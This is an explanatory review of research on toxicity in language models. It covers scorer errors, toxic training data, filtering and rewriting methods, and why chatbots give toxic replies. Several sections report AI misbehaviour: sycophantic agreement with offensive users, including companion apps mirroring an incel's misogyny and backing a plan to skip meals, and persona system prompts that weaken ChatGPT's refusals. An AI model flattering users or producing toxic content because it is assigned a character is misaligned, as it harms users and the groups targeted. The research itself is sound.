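The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting text, to about the level of an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its predictions worsened more on text about actresses than about male actors, more on text about marginalised ethnic groups than about European Americans, and more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) had found a similar gap between the two dialects when testing other detoxified models on tweets.

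Perspective can even make a model look more toxic towards speakers of one dialect. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts for the original model, its toxicity probability under Perspective was 0.72 for African-American English and 0.59 for White-aligned English. Human raters gave the two sets of continuations almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10. They rated only 100 continuations for each dialect, so they could have missed a small difference.

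These experiments used a base model from 2021, but the point about rare toxicity applies even more to current assistants, whose output is much less toxic. The raters also disagreed with each other fairly often, so no scorer could have matched them all.

### Harmless text flagged, hateful text missed

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested Perspective and four other commercial moderation services on four datasets, each balanced between hateful or toxic texts and harmless ones. Perspective's errors varied greatly with the kind of text:

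| Dataset | Kind of text | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful or toxic texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Comments on news sites | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| HateXplain | Short posts, with explicit hate | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| SBIC | Real posts, with implied stereotypes | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written statements, with implicit hate | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Perspective did best on Civil Comments, whose raters answered nearly the same question as the people who labelled Perspective's training data. On ToxiGen, it missed three quarters of the hateful statements, yet it scored a random hateful statement above a random harmless one 83% of the time. Much of the implicit hate therefore raised the score, but not enough to reach the cut-off. A study that counts only scores above 0.5 discards this information.

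The services relied heavily on words for groups, such as "black". In one of Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" was scored as toxic. Perspective also tends to flag reclaimed slurs and counterspeech (replies that argue against hate). Implicit hate often contains none of the words that raise a score. Errors also differ by language. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97.

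These errors can cause two chatbots to be ranked in the wrong order. A chatbot that talks kindly about gay people may get a higher toxicity score than one that insinuates that a new colleague steals.

### Refusals that repeat an insult

Counterspeech often quotes the words it objects to. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) explains the resulting classifier errors with the philosophical distinction between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "I deleted the comment calling them dumb" mentions an insult without insulting anyone, but a classifier may flag the sentence anyway.

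A chatbot's refusal can repeat the insult it rejects. If a user asks it to agree that everyone from the next town is a lazy liar, it might answer, "I don't agree that people there are lazy liars." A scorer that receives only the reply could rate it as highly toxic because it contains the insult, even though it is what the chatbot should have said. Models that explain their refusals would then score worse than models that just say they can't help.

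*TriEval* (2026), an evaluation pipeline for language models, detects refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I can't", and for the word "harmful". It gives any reply that contains one of them a toxicity score of 0.05 without sending it to a judge. This keeps polite refusals from being scored as toxic, but "I'm sorry you were ever born" would also get 0.05.

### What could replace Perspective

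Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative to Perspective. Anyone can download it and keep the same version indefinitely, which avoids silent retraining. But Unitary, which developed it, trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of what is toxic. Unitary warns in the documentation that Detoxify rates swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone, and that it is biased against vulnerable minorities. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen.

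OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without renaming the service, as Jigsaw could with Perspective. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard are open, and developers can use the prompt to define what gets flagged. Results then depend on that definition as well as the model, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* warns that researchers track their prompts no better than Jigsaw tracked its models. Guard models may also measure something other than toxicity. In one example from *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Llama Guard gave a text about buying marijuana seeds a score of 0.93, while Perspective gave it 0.08.

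Many researchers now ask a general-purpose language model to rate toxicity, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten such models with people on 521 sentences. Fifteen people rated each sentence from 1 to 7. The models' ratings differed from the human average by 0.61 points, compared with 0.97 for the classifier Perspective and 1.31 for the classifier Detoxify. The comparison is a little unfair to the classifiers, because the study converted their probabilities to a severity scale, and those probabilities were never meant to measure severity.

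The judges' ratings also depended on the rating scale and the underlying model. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges overestimated toxicity, probably because they treated zero as neutral. Changing only the model moved the average by up to 0.53 points, and no model was consistently the best. Averaging the ratings of three judges built on different models reduced the deviation from the human average by about 35%.

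A language model had written the sentences in that test to vary in toxicity. Judges do much worse on ordinary comments. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million comments from news sites. Haiku labeled 22% of them toxic, while the majority of human raters did so for 7.6%. One reason was the word "you". Among comments that the raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those that used a form of it at least four times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

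All seven language models in the study had this bias. It also created a false trend in Haiku's labels. Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often, so discussions appeared to grow more toxic, while the human labels showed a slight decline in toxicity. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic strengthened the false trend, as did showing it the comment being answered.

In the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations, Yue and Vance found that the word "you" did not raise Haiku's overall rate of false alarms, though Haiku flagged messages with three or more uses more often than messages with none. This evidence is reassuring so far, because chatbots say "you" constantly and false alarms triggered by the word could be a serious problem for evaluating them.

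Judges perform about as well as good specialised classifiers on text written by language models. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels for hate on 86.4% of an older set of outputs and 87.6% of a newer one. Its F1 on the older set was 0.865, compared with 0.864 for the TweetHate classifier. Of the 900 outputs in the newer set, it flagged 58 that people considered harmless and missed 19 that they considered hateful. Judges may have a clearer advantage outside English. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) covers nine languages, and Chinese was the only one in which a specialised toxicity classifier matched human ratings better than every judge.

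Like Perspective, a judge that runs on a company's servers can change or disappear. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using open models with a recorded version, publishing the prompts for any judge, and using human labels where possible.

People can correct a judge's toxicity rate by labeling only a sample of the replies. Suppose a judge flags 5% of a chatbot's 10,000 replies as toxic. People then check a random 500, of which the judge had flagged 6%, and find only 2.4% toxic. The judge's rate in this sample was 3.6 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all the replies is 5% minus 3.6 points, or 1.4%. The correction works on average even if the judge is badly biased, although an accurate judge makes the estimate more precise. Yue and Vance developed a version that selects which texts people check instead of drawing them evenly at random. With this version,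 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the false trend that Haiku had produced across more than a million comments.

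## How much of the toxicity comes from the training data?

A base model learns insults only from its training text. This does not establish how much toxic text it takes to make a model toxic, or whether leaving that text out would solve the problem. Counts of toxic text in existing corpora are a starting point, but experiments that change the training text and measure the resulting model's toxicity are more informative.

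### Toxic text on the web

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, about 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to score these documents and those in the OpenWebText Corpus, an open replica of WebText from which they took their prompts. They found that 4.3% of WebText documents were toxic, compared with 2.1% in the replica, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive and sexually explicit subreddits (Reddit's forums).

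The replica includes each document's web address, so the team could look up where it had been linked. At least 212,000 documents, about 3%, were linked from subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted), and these were much more toxic than the rest. WebText has no such records, but it shares at least 2.3 million documents with the replica. From this overlap, Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 had trained on at least 40,000 documents shared in The_Donald, a quarantined subreddit, and 4,000 shared in WhiteRights, a banned one. At least 272,000 of the overlapping documents came from news sites rated low or mixed for factual reliability, and less reliable sites tended to have more toxic documents.

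Not all of these documents are themselves abusive. One of the two that Gehman and colleagues print repeats insults about Melania Trump's accent to accuse the left of misogyny. A model trained to predict the next word learns the insults regardless of why the document repeats them.

Toxic text also comes from respectable sources. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compared the parts of the Pile, a public training corpus with 22 sources. Books scored highest for toxicity, because novels contain swearing and sex, but they also had some of the best-written text. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on books, generated toxic text without a prompt more readily than the later models that Gehman and colleagues tested.

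The 2% and 4% figures are rough. Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of C4, a large web scrape from 2019, when they filtered out everything with a Perspective score above 0.5. The corpora differ, but the gap is so large that the two teams probably also scored long documents and counted what they removed in different ways.

### Conversations from Reddit and Twitter

According to Longpre and colleagues, conversations, forums and social media made up half the training data of LaMDA, Google's dialogue model of 2021.

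In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) ran a classifier for hate speech and offensive language on four popular dialogue datasets. They then trained two small dialogue models on the Twitter dataset and classified the models' replies to further Twitter messages. The table includes one of these models, HRED, with two ways of choosing a reply.

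| Text | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit discussions of politics | 2.38% | 4.50% |
| Twitter conversations | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| Film dialogue | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Technical support for Ubuntu | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| HRED trained on Twitter, random sampling | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| HRED trained on Twitter, beam search | 0.01% | 0.21% |

With random sampling, HRED was about as offensive as the people it had learned from. Beam search, which searches for the most probable whole reply, made the same model about 19 times less offensive, probably because the most probable reply to most messages is bland. So the rate of toxic text in the data doesn't determine the rate in the output.

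The classifier mistakenly labeled "killing a process" (stopping a program) as hate speech until the team corrected for it. Political arguments are also not very typical of Reddit, so the first row is weak evidence about the site as a whole.

Users can also teach a chatbot to be toxic if it keeps learning from them after release. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* studies this risk.

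### Changing the data changes the model

Counting the toxic documents in a corpus can't show that they caused the toxic output. To test whether they did, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents from the OpenWebText Corpus, using non-toxic documents for one version and toxic documents for another. For a third version, they put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" label before each training document, then put the "non-toxic" label before every test prompt. The numbers are toxicity probabilities over 25 continuations.

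| Further training | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Non-toxic documents | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Toxic documents | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Labelled documents | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

On non-toxic prompts, extra training on clean text lowered the toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.23, while extra training on toxic text raised it to 0.77. Extra training alone can't explain both changes, because they went in opposite directions. These probabilities imply that at least 2.6% of individual continuations were toxic before the extra training, compared with at least 1.0% after training on clean text and at least 5.7% after training on toxic text.

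After further training on clean text, GPT-2 still produced toxic text for 59% of the toxic prompts. It had already trained on WebText, and Gehman and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised toxic passages, or that toxic examples are harder to unlearn than others. If this earlier training fully explained the result, a model that had never trained on toxic text should produce it much less often.

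Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, trained models from scratch on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. For some models, they first used clean text to replace every training example that the Detoxify classifier scored above 0.25. This lowered a billion-parameter model's toxicity probability from 0.34 to 0.20 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.85 to 0.51 on toxic ones. Detoxify also scored the output, which favours the filter, but half the toxic prompts still led to a toxic continuation.

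Coalson and colleagues point out that a filter that scores whole documents can miss a nasty sentence in a long, otherwise harmless document. The model can probably also assemble insults from harmless text. Its training data will include the word "stupid" in complaints about parking rules, for example, and a prompt that ends mid-quarrel gives it a context for using the word as an insult.

### What the data leaves unexplained

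CTRL had a toxicity probability of 0.44 on non-toxic prompts, even with its control code for Wikipedia. This doesn't show that clean data like Wikipedia produces a toxic model, because CTRL was also trained on text from web links. Gehman and colleagues at one point describe it as trained only on Wikipedia, but they also ran the same model with the code for web links.

Toxicity also depends on the prompt. When CTRL was given only the Wikipedia code, it was clearly less toxic than the other models, but most of this advantage disappeared when it was also given half a sentence from the web to continue. For the GPT-2 version trained on toxic documents, a harmless prompt lowered the probability of producing toxic text from 0.93 without a prompt to 0.77.

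A corpus with few toxic documents can still teach a model that insults are likely in certain contexts. The training data determines what the model can produce, and the prompt and sampling method influence how often it produces toxic text. Cleaning the corpus does not change the prompt or the sampling method.

### What filtering costs

Developers have used toxicity filters for years, from lists of banned words to classifiers. To find out what the filters do, Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4 and the Pile. They removed documents above a given Perspective score or, in an "inverse" filter, the documents with the very lowest scores. They then measured how much toxic text each model produced, how well it recognised toxic text and how well it answered questions. These are some of the results for C4:

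| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Hate detection (DynaHate, round 4) | Question answering, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (inverse filter) | 92% | 49.6 | 87.8 | 85.7 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 41.8 | 84.6 | 84.2 | 0 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3 | 81.1 | 83.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0 | 65.2 | 81.9 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8 | 55.0 | 75.6 | −2.7 |

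The strictest filter halved toxic output on non-toxic prompts. It also made the model worse at recognising hate speech, even though Longpre and colleagues had trained every model on labelled examples of hate speech before this test. A chatbot that doesn't recognise an insult to a group of people may well agree with it.

The size of this drop depends on the test. DynaHate consists of adversarial examples, which are meant to be hard. On ToxiGen's statements, the same filter lowered the score only from 91.1 to 90.2. On the Pile, the strictest filter lowered the DynaHate score by less than three points, but it also reduced toxic output less, from 44.4 to only 31.4 on non-toxic prompts.

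The loss in question answering could come from having less training data, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. But that is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the inverse filter also removed data and the scores went up. A separate filter for well-written text removed more than half of C4, and the model still answered questions slightly better than the unfiltered one. This filter also made the models more toxic, which is less surprising given how much swearing books contain. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per version of the data, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

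Besides these drawbacks, Welbl and colleagues found that strict filtering does the most harm to a model's predictions of text by and about minorities. Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should use pretraining to teach a model to recognise toxicity, and use later methods to stop it from producing toxic text.

Another approach keeps the toxic text but changes what the model learns from it. Coalson and colleagues use influence functions, which estimate how much more probable a given output would become if a training example had slightly more weight. They first tried deleting the documents with the most influence on toxic output. Removing up to a tenth of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model much worse at predicting text.

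Many of these influential documents had a large effect simply because they contained common words and punctuation. The team's own method, IF-Guide, therefore looks at single tokens and subtracts their influence on harmless output from their influence on toxic output. It selects at most 2% of the tokens in the corpus, including the immediate neighbours of the worst ones. Training then minimises this loss, where $T$ is the set of selected tokens:

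$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{j\notin T}\log P(x_j\mid x_{<j})+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log P(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

The first term is ordinary next-token training. The second has the opposite sign and makes the selected tokens less probable. $\lambda$ (here 1) sets the strength of the penalty.

Across all prompts, the toxicity probability of the billion-parameter model fell from 0.59 to 0.07, compared with 0.36 for the filter. When measured by a classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity, it fell from 0.56 to 0.23, compared with 0.41 for the filter. The model's accuracy in predicting the last word of a story passage also fell, from 51% to 46%, while the filter lowered it by about two points. These models are tiny by current standards, and Coalson and colleagues expect, but do not show, that the loss in accuracy would shrink with more data.

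### Pretraining on 4chan

If later training can suppress toxic output, developers should perhaps judge a corpus by how the model behaves after that training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They trained it on clean text from C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. They kept the clean text at about 20 billion tokens while raising the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, and trained two models at each share.

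Without further treatment, the models generally became more toxic as the share of 4chan text grew. They also became better at detecting toxicity, and a moderate amount of 4chan text slightly improved their general knowledge. The team then tried several treatments:

- **Prompting:** an instruction to keep all output respectful and free of toxic content.
- **SFT and DPO:** training on general-purpose example replies, and on general-purpose preference data.
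- **Steering:** a method called inference-time intervention, which shifts the activity of 30 of the network's components away from toxicity while the model generates text.

The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Perspective scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

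| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
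| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model started out more toxic than the clean model but was less toxic after every treatment. The difference was small after SFT and large after DPO, which lowered the 4chan model's RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.1 to 13.0 but hardly improved the clean model's. On the same test, the instruction to be respectful nearly halved the 4chan model's score but did not improve the clean model's.

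The same strength of steering damaged the 4chan model's predictions more than the clean model's, so comparing the two at equal strength makes the steering results look better than they are. Comparing models with similar loss is fairer. The 4chan model with weak steering is less toxic on both tests than the clean model with medium steering, and it has a lower loss. The 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering have nearly the same loss, but the 4chan model does far better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

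With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose at higher percentages, though it stayed below the clean model's. DPO worked best at 10% or 15%, depending on the test.

Li and colleagues explain the benefit by how a network stores concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and a network with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept, where each $v$ is a direction of length 1:

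$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

If toxicity is rare in the training text, the model may store it along nearly the same direction as something unrelated. Pushing the model away from toxicity then disturbs the other concept too. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, rare concepts became less entangled with more examples of them in the training data.

In one study of Olmo-1B, researchers trained simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless statements using the activity of one model component at a time. The classifiers were more accurate for a model trained with 25% 4chan text than for one trained on clean data, which suggests that the 4chan text made toxicity easier to separate from other concepts. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but more components yielded highly accurate classifiers, and steering uses those components.

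This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The classifiers were used to compare only 0% and 25% 4chan text, whereas steering worked best at 10%. If only a clearer representation of toxicity mattered, one might expect the benefit to keep growing as more 4chan text was added. Perhaps the representation improves quickly at first, while the amount of toxicity to suppress keeps rising.

It isn't known whether the result holds for large models. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on over 200 times as much text as Li and colleagues used, and a bigger network has more dimensions, which may make overlap less necessary. An ordinary web corpus already contains some toxic text, so the experiment doesn't mean that developers should add 4chan posts to one. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right share of toxic text by experiment. Their tests measured text continuations, not conversations.

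### Rewriting toxic text instead of deleting it

A developer can also rewrite a toxic document so that it keeps its information and loses its abuse. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, do this as follows:

1. They instruct a language model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite a toxic text without changing its meaning.
2. They train a second, smaller model on toxic text. Before each token of the rewrite, they compare the two models' predictions and make the tokens that the toxic model most favours less likely. The further apart the predictions are, the more tokens they suppress and the more strongly.
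3. They generate several versions and keep the one with the best combination of a low Detoxify score and similarity to the original.

They applied this method to a dataset of hate speech, fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten data and tested them with ToxiGen's prompts. The toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and from 0.59 to 0.16 for Llama 2 7B. The method also worked for hatred of people with disabilities, which the team had left out of the rewritten data. In that category, GPT2-XL's toxicity probability fell from 0.40 to 0.19.

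The variety of word pairs in the models' output fell by about half, and the text scored lower on an automatic measure of fluency. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by one point for GPT2-XL and by four for Falcon-7B.

All four models had already learned from ordinary web text, so the experiment resembles Gehman and colleagues' further training of GPT-2 more than a test of pretraining, even though its aim was to clean data before pretraining. The main comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned on ordinary harmless text, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rewriting. Detoxify both selected the rewrites and scored the final models, so any insult it misses could pass both times.

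The instruction alone lowered GPT2-XL's toxicity probability only to 0.48, so most of the improvement came from suppressing tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter rewriting model, suppression made almost no difference, which suggests that it matters less when the rewriting model is more capable. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) supports this, reporting that a sufficiently capable general-purpose model can detoxify text without a specialised model or classifier.

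*Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrote text at the scale of pretraining, using Llama 3.1 8B to turn harmful web text into over 100 billion tokens of text that explains the harm. The instructions required every sentence to be safe on its own. A model can learn from such text that a stereotype exists and why it is hurtful, which it could not learn if a filter had removed the page. But it may see few examples of how people phrase the stereotype, and Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that a model without such examples could be worse at recognising the stereotype when a user brings it up.

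## Why does conversation draw toxic replies from a model?

Half a sentence from the web gives a model only a few words to continue. A chatbot has much more to go on, because the software around the model gives it the whole conversation so far before every reply, usually with a system prompt at the start. If $s$ is the system prompt, $u_i$ the user's $i$-th message and $y_i$ the model's reply to it, the model draws its $t$-th reply from this distribution:

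$$P(y_t\mid s,u_1,y_1,u_2,y_2,\dots,u_t)$$

Anything in the model's input can make an insult more likely. The model can match the tone of the latest message, $u_t$, and *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the kinds of toxicity in a prompt often reappear in the response. The message may also contain an opinion that the model can endorse. The system prompt can assign the model an unpleasant character. The conversation history includes the model's own replies, so one rude answer can make the next more likely.

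### Agreement with offensive comments

Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, measured what Dinan and colleagues call the yea-sayer effect. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019, choosing half because a classifier had judged the last comment offensive, and had two models add a reply to each. One was DialoGPT, a small dialogue model trained on 147 million Reddit threads. The other was GPT-3, prompted with a note that the text was a Reddit conversation. Five crowd workers per thread labelled each comment and reply as offensive or safe, and marked whether it agreed with the comments before it.

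People agreed with the comment in 41.6% of their replies to offensive comments, compared with 12.9% of their replies to safe ones. Both models showed a weaker form of this pattern and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

The pattern may reflect who replies rather than how much Reddit users enjoy insults. Baheti and colleagues suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't reply to it, so a model learns mainly from the replies of those who sympathise.

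GPT-3 gave 389 offensive replies and DialoGPT gave 179. Only 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of people's. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data, which seems to have mainly reduced its use of profanity.

The team then tried to train DialoGPT out of this behaviour, using about 250,000 threads that their classifiers had labelled for each attempt. One version learned only from replies that were safe and took no side. Another learned from all kinds of replies, each with a label in front, and received the "safe" and "neutral" labels during the test. Two people judged the replies to 250 offensive threads, with Facebook's BlenderBot for comparison:

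| Model | Agrees with the offensive comment | Disagrees | Reply is offensive | Reply is plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, unchanged | 21.2% | 7.2% | 26.0% | 65.2% |
| DialoGPT, safe and neutral replies only | 17.2% | 8.4% | 18.4% | 77.2% |
| DialoGPT, labelled replies | 21.6% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 84.0% |
| BlenderBot | 26.0% | 14.4% | 13.6% | 91.2% |

The better of the two attempts reduced agreement by about a fifth and offensive replies by almost 30%. Labels hardly helped.

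BlenderBot, which Facebook had fine-tuned on 5,000 polite conversations, was the least offensive model, but it also agreed the most, often with openings like "I know right?". At least 12% of its replies agreed with an offensive comment without counting as offensive themselves, so the rate of offensive replies alone makes it look better than it was. Training DialoGPT on safe replies, regardless of their stance, also reduced offensive replies but increased agreement. As measured by classifiers, offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, while agreement rose from 13.8% to 18.4%.

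The retrained versions had little chance to learn to object, because the team found only about 10,000 replies that clearly disagreed with the comment before them and left those replies out.

These results come from older systems, none of which had preference training. Newer assistants agree less readily, at least in English. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on the same 353 opinions about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism, in six languages. The table shows how often each model agreed in three of those languages.

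| Model | English | Arabic | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3% | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 45% | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11% | 36% | 43% |

The prompts made it easy not to agree by attributing each opinion to "one of my friends" rather than to the user, and by offering "neutral" as an answer. Someone who states an opinion as their own may get a warmer response. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent judgements of opinions with their replies to users who held them. Full agreement was the least common stance, but models that had disagreed with an opinion when judging it independently often partly agreed when replying to the user, even if they had judged the opinion to be a problem, such as misinformation.

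Researchers call this tendency to agree with and flatter users sycophancy. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often a model with a stable view of some choice changes sides after learning only what the user prefers. The rate ranged from 5% to 56% across models and was lower for more capable ones. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested gave more considerations for the user's side than against it, with no significant trend since 2024.

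These studies measure agreement in general, so they don't show how often a current assistant endorses a slur. They do suggest that models still tend to agree with the user, though now more often in part than with a full endorsement like "I know right?".

The tendency to support or mirror the user is much stronger on companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) used a language model to play nine users in conversations with Replika, one of these apps. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder. The ninth was an incel, a member of an online community of men known for misogyny. Across 1,674 exchanges, 90.9% of Replika's replies supported or mirrored the user, and 1.4% rejected what the user had said or set a boundary.

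Juneja and Lomidze classed 15.2% of the replies as harmful. Much of that harm isn't toxicity in the sense used here, as when Replika promised to support a user's plan to skip a day's meals. The incel's conversations come closer. When he complained about women, Replika answered that they never consider how their choices affect "guys like you". In the scenario about violent fantasies, 31% of Replika's replies were harmful. Still, 18 of Replika's 23 boundary-setting replies went to the incel.

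In a repeat of the test on Character.ai, another companion app, 35.7% of replies were harmful. Supportive replies to users who expressed a harmful belief were harmful 34.6% of the time on Character.ai and 13.8% on Replika. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and its labels matched human judgement on 87% of a sample from Replika.

### Toxic replies to harmless messages

A user doesn't have to say anything offensive to get a toxic reply. Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, sent comments from Reddit and from 4chan's politics board to two older chatbots, a small BlenderBot with 90 million parameters and TwitterBot, with over 700 million. Perspective scored the messages and the replies, with 0.5 as the cut-off. Si and colleagues give their results as shares of all exchanges. Dividing by the number of messages of each kind gives the chance of a toxic reply:

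| Source of the messages | Chatbot | After a non-toxic message | After a toxic message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, politics | BlenderBot (small) | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| 4chan, politics | TwitterBot | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Reddit, politics | BlenderBot (small) | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Reddit, politics | TwitterBot | 1.7% | 13.1% |
| Reddit, films | BlenderBot (small) | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Reddit, films | TwitterBot | 1.0% | 8.1% |

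On Reddit, a toxic message made a toxic reply six to eight times as likely. But most messages are non-toxic, so between 38% and 62% of toxic replies, depending on the chatbot and the source, still followed a message that Perspective classified as non-toxic.

Some of those messages were probably harmful, since Perspective misses a lot of implicit hate. 4chan's politics board has plenty of it, which may be why the rates there are so much higher than on Reddit. However, both chatbots chose their replies with beam search, and the rates could well have been higher with random sampling, as they were for Henderson and colleagues' model.

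### Assigned characters

Developers often use the system prompt to give a chatbot a character, such as a patient tutor or a pirate. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) tested how this affected gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model of March 2023. Its system prompts told the model to speak exactly like one of 90 personas. Most were historical figures, from dictators to athletes, and others were ordinary names or bare descriptions such as "a bad person".

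The researchers then asked each persona about 123 subjects, including countries, religions, races and professions, mainly with requests like "Say something bad about" the subject. The model answered each request five times, and the researchers kept the highest Perspective score. They also had each persona complete 2,000 of the RealToxicityPrompts openings, once each, and measured how often the model complied with requests for toxic content.

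| Persona | Toxicity about the subjects | Complies with the request | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |
| Politicians in democracies | 0.18 | 59% | 0.12 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |

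Telling a model to talk like a bad person is close to telling it to be toxic, so the score of 0.62 isn't very surprising. The "a normal person" persona doesn't call for rudeness, yet the model complied almost three times as often as it did with no persona. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from weaker refusals. The historical figures raised toxicity only slightly on the half-sentences from the web, which didn't ask for anything toxic.

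The model also tended to be more toxic when it played people with worse reputations. Its toxicity was 0.35 as Richard Nixon and 0.13 as Nelson Mandela. Across personas, toxicity had a correlation of 0.7 with the probability that a related OpenAI model assigned to the persona being "bad".

The wording of the request also affected toxicity. Responses to "Say something bad about" averaged 0.28 across the personas, compared with 0.17 for the neutral "Say something about". Even with the neutral wording, more than 8% of responses scored above 0.5.

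The model's responses were more toxic about some groups than others. Responses about sexual orientations had the highest average toxicity of the categories tested (0.33), and those about races had the lowest (0.22). Within races, responses about Northern Europeans scored 0.29 and responses about Africans 0.10. Responses about men and non-binary people were more toxic than those about women. When the model played a dictator, its responses were more toxic about former colonial powers than about other countries.

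Deshpande and colleagues suspect that the human feedback used in RLHF represented some groups better than others, but they didn't test this. Perspective's bias toward scoring text as more toxic when it contains words for groups, such as "gay", could also explain part of the result for sexual orientation. This bias is less likely to explain the racial pattern, because the same bias against "black" should push scores the other way.

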